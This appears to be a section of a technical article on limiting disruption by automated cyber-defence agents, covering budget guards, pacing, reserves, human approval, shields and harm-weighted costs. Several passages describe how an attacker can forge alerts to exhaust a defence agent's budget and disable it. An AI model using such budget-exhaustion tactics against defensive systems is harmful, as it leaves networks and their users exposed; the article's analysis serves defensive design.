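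Their simplest example applies directly to a response agent. Suppose the agent has 500 steps and a budget of 250 units, and each isolation in the first half prevents half a unit of damage. In the second half, each isolation prevents either one unit of damage or none, and the agent doesn't know which.

If the second half is worthless, the best plan in hindsight spends the whole budget in the first half and earns 125. If the second half is valuable, the best plan isolates at random in half of all steps and earns 187.5. The agent's safest compromise is to spend 200 units in the first half, which earns 100 if the second half is worthless and 150 if it is valuable. In both cases, the best plan in hindsight earns 5/4 as much as the compromise.

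This factor is the *competitive ratio*, which is the reward of the best fixed, possibly random, choice in hindsight divided by the reward of the algorithm. Using more elaborate sequences, the researchers show that no algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than log T, where T is the number of rounds, and they give an algorithm that matches this rate. The lower bound holds even if the player sees the exact reward and cost of every option before each choice. It would still apply to an agent that could recognise every forged alert, because an attacker can open with genuine but minor intrusions.

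A 500-step episode with a single budget of 20 units is too short for the algorithm's theorem to guarantee any reward. The leading factor in the guarantee is ln T, where T is the number of steps, or about 6.2 here. That factor alone would secure roughly 16% of the hindsight reward, but the theorem also subtracts a correction that grows with √T/B, where B is the budget. Here √500/20 is above 1, which leaves no guarantee.

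The original ratio also grows in proportion to m, the number of budgets. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) credits Kesselheim and Singla with reducing that factor from m to log m.

Small budgets are even worse when the player sees a signal, such as an alert, before each choice. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if B is below √T, there is a sequence of events on which no algorithm can earn more than B²/T of the reward of the best mixture of response rules. With a budget of 5 and 500 steps, that is 5%. Two of Silva's three limits, 10 false-alarm responses and 20 firewall changes, are below √500 ≈ 22.4, though for a budget of 20 the bound still allows 80%. These are worst cases, and an attacker who has to work through real machines may not be able to produce them.

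### Pacing, reserves and human approval

Releasing 4 units per 100 steps is a simple form of *pacing*. The opening burst then uses only the first 4 units, and the agent still prevents 356 units of damage. In quiet times the value drops from 502 to 445, because alerts cluster by chance and some clusters exceed the allowance.

Pacing also means that an attacker needs fewer forged alerts to create a short gap. Four disable the agent for the rest of a 100-step period, which may be all the time an intruder needs. To disable it for the whole episode, the attacker has to forge four alerts at the start of every period. The total is still only 20, but the attack lasts long enough for people to notice.

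A *reserve* sets aside part of the budget for critical machines. If 5 of the 20 units are reserved for payment servers, no number of forged alerts on laptops can use them up. The attacker would have to trigger alerts on the payment servers themselves, which usually means reaching them first. The drawback is that the agent stops at 15 isolations in an episode where only laptops are under attack, even if all the alerts are real.

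Actions that expire automatically limit the harm of each mistake. The guard could approve isolation for one hour at a time and count each renewal against the budget. The disruption from each approval is then known in advance, as the guarantee requires, and a forged alert isolates a machine for an hour instead of a day. A patient intruder can wait out the hour, so somebody has to investigate before it ends.

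The guard can also hand decisions to a person when the budget runs low. Suppose it approves the first 15 isolations automatically and sends the rest to an analyst. The analyst receives about five requests in a normal episode, but about 35 when an attacker forges 30 alerts. The attacker then uses up the analyst's time instead of the budget. Automatic isolations still can't exceed 15, but later ones have to wait for the analyst.

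An automated defence can also ask a person for help based on the evidence instead of the budget. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) addresses the concern that manipulated monitoring data makes automated defences overreact. Its system allows a disruptive step only after certain investigative steps. It also compares a policy that looks for threats with a more conservative one, and asks a person for help when the two disagree or the evidence is weak.

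On a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. At a rate of 1.8%, 10,000 harmless events would produce 180 false alarms, nine times a budget of 20. A fixed dataset also can't show how an attacker would adapt to the investigation rules.

### Policies that know what is left

A guard works with any policy, but a policy can't ration its budget unless the remaining amount is one of its inputs. The method of Sootla and colleagues adds this input, so it combines well with a guard. They implement it as a wrapper around the simulator, which leaves the training algorithm almost unchanged.

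Because the budget is only the starting value of an input, a security team could change it without retraining. In a double-pendulum task, policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better. When the researchers removed the input, the policy became too cautious, left part of the budget unused and performed worse. A response agent like Silva's would need to handle several budgets at once, which the researchers did not address.

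In the alert example, the best policy with this input and a strict cap has a value between 516 and 550 in normal times. The earlier rule that stops at 20 isolations has a value of 516, and the best policy for an average budget has a value of 550.

The input doesn't protect against the opening burst, however. A policy trained on normal alerts learns to spend a unit whenever a strong alert arrives, since no later alert is worth more. It would spend all 20 units on the 20 forgeries, just as the frozen policy does. The policy would learn to hold units back only if its training included such bursts.

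### Shields built from formal rules

A budget counter is a simple case of a *shield*, a component that keeps a learned policy within a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build shields from a safety rule in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time, and a coarse model of what the environment can do. An algorithm treats these as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and finds the actions that always leave a safe way to continue.

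A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. The second arrangement works with a frozen policy. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A refused Restore could then become a Remove instead of a wasted step.

Unlike a plain counter, a shield can block an action that could break a limit later. In one example, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. To prevent overflow, the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

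Firewall changes need the same kind of foresight, because an agent that has used up its 20 changes can't reopen the zones it has blocked. A shield could ensure that every blocked zone can be reopened by reserving one change for each, which would allow at most ten blocks per episode.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields prevent violations as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. This condition is easy to meet for a rule about the agent's own actions, because the designer sets their costs. It is harder to meet for a rule about the network, such as keeping two login servers reachable, because an intruder may well do something that the model left out.

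The shields also interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. They block actions more often when the model is coarser.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) uses a constraint solver instead. Before the agent acts, the solver checks whether the proposed action would break any of a list of requirements. If it would, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another action in the same time step. New requirements can be added without redesigning the learning algorithm.

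Some requirements depend on effects that nobody can predict, so the system checks them after the action. A failed check leads to a penalty, but the disruption has already happened, so only checks made before the action can enforce a hard budget.

In a simulation modelled on systems such as smart grids, the trained agent defeated several types of attacker in 99% of cases. The requirements checked in advance covered the energy use and number of active detectors. The cost of reinstalling devices, including healthy ones, was instead part of the reward, so the result provides little evidence about disruption budgets.

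### Counted units and real harm

The guard limits its counter, which may have little to do with the harm to the business. If every isolation counts as one unit, a budget of 20 allows the system to isolate twenty laptops, which inconveniences twenty people, or twenty payment servers, which could stop the company from taking money. An attacker who can trigger alerts on either kind of machine can choose the more harmful one.

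Silva counts every Restore as one unit, whatever the machine. But the rule that screens his agents' actions weights servers twice as heavily as users' machines when estimating the risk from a compromise. The design therefore treats a server as more important to protect but no more disruptive to take offline.

The guarantee can extend to real harm if the designer can bound the harm per unit of cost. If an action with cost c never does more than κc of harm, an episode with budget d does at most κd. For example, if isolating a laptop does 1 unit of harm, isolating a payment server does 50 and both cost 1, then κ = 50, and a budget of 20 permits up to 1,000 units of harm. The machine whose isolation does the most harm per unit of cost determines this bound, and an attacker has good reason to look for that machine.

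Counting each payment server isolation as 50 against the budget would reduce κ to 1. But a guard with a budget of 20 would then never allow the agent to isolate one, so payment servers would need a separate budget or human approval.

Estimates of the harm from disrupting a system also go out of date. A payroll server matters more on the day before payday, so an estimate based on an ordinary day will be too low then.

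The harm from isolating several machines is not always the sum of the harms from isolating each one. If two servers provide the same service, isolating one may do no harm, while isolating both stops the service. A fixed penalty per machine cannot express this, but a limit on how many copies may be down at once can, as in a Kubernetes PodDisruptionBudget. PodDisruptionBudgets work best for simple applications with several copies. *KEP-4563*, a Kubernetes proposal for a new eviction interface, warns that current tools remove pods without regard to the application, which can cause many problems.

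The counter also doesn't measure the damage from intrusions that go unanswered after the guard starts refusing actions. In the opening-burst attack, it would show 20 units used and no violation, although the agent stopped no intrusions. A security team should therefore also log every refused action. A long run of refusals early in an episode is a clear sign that either the budget is too small or somebody is trying to exhaust it.
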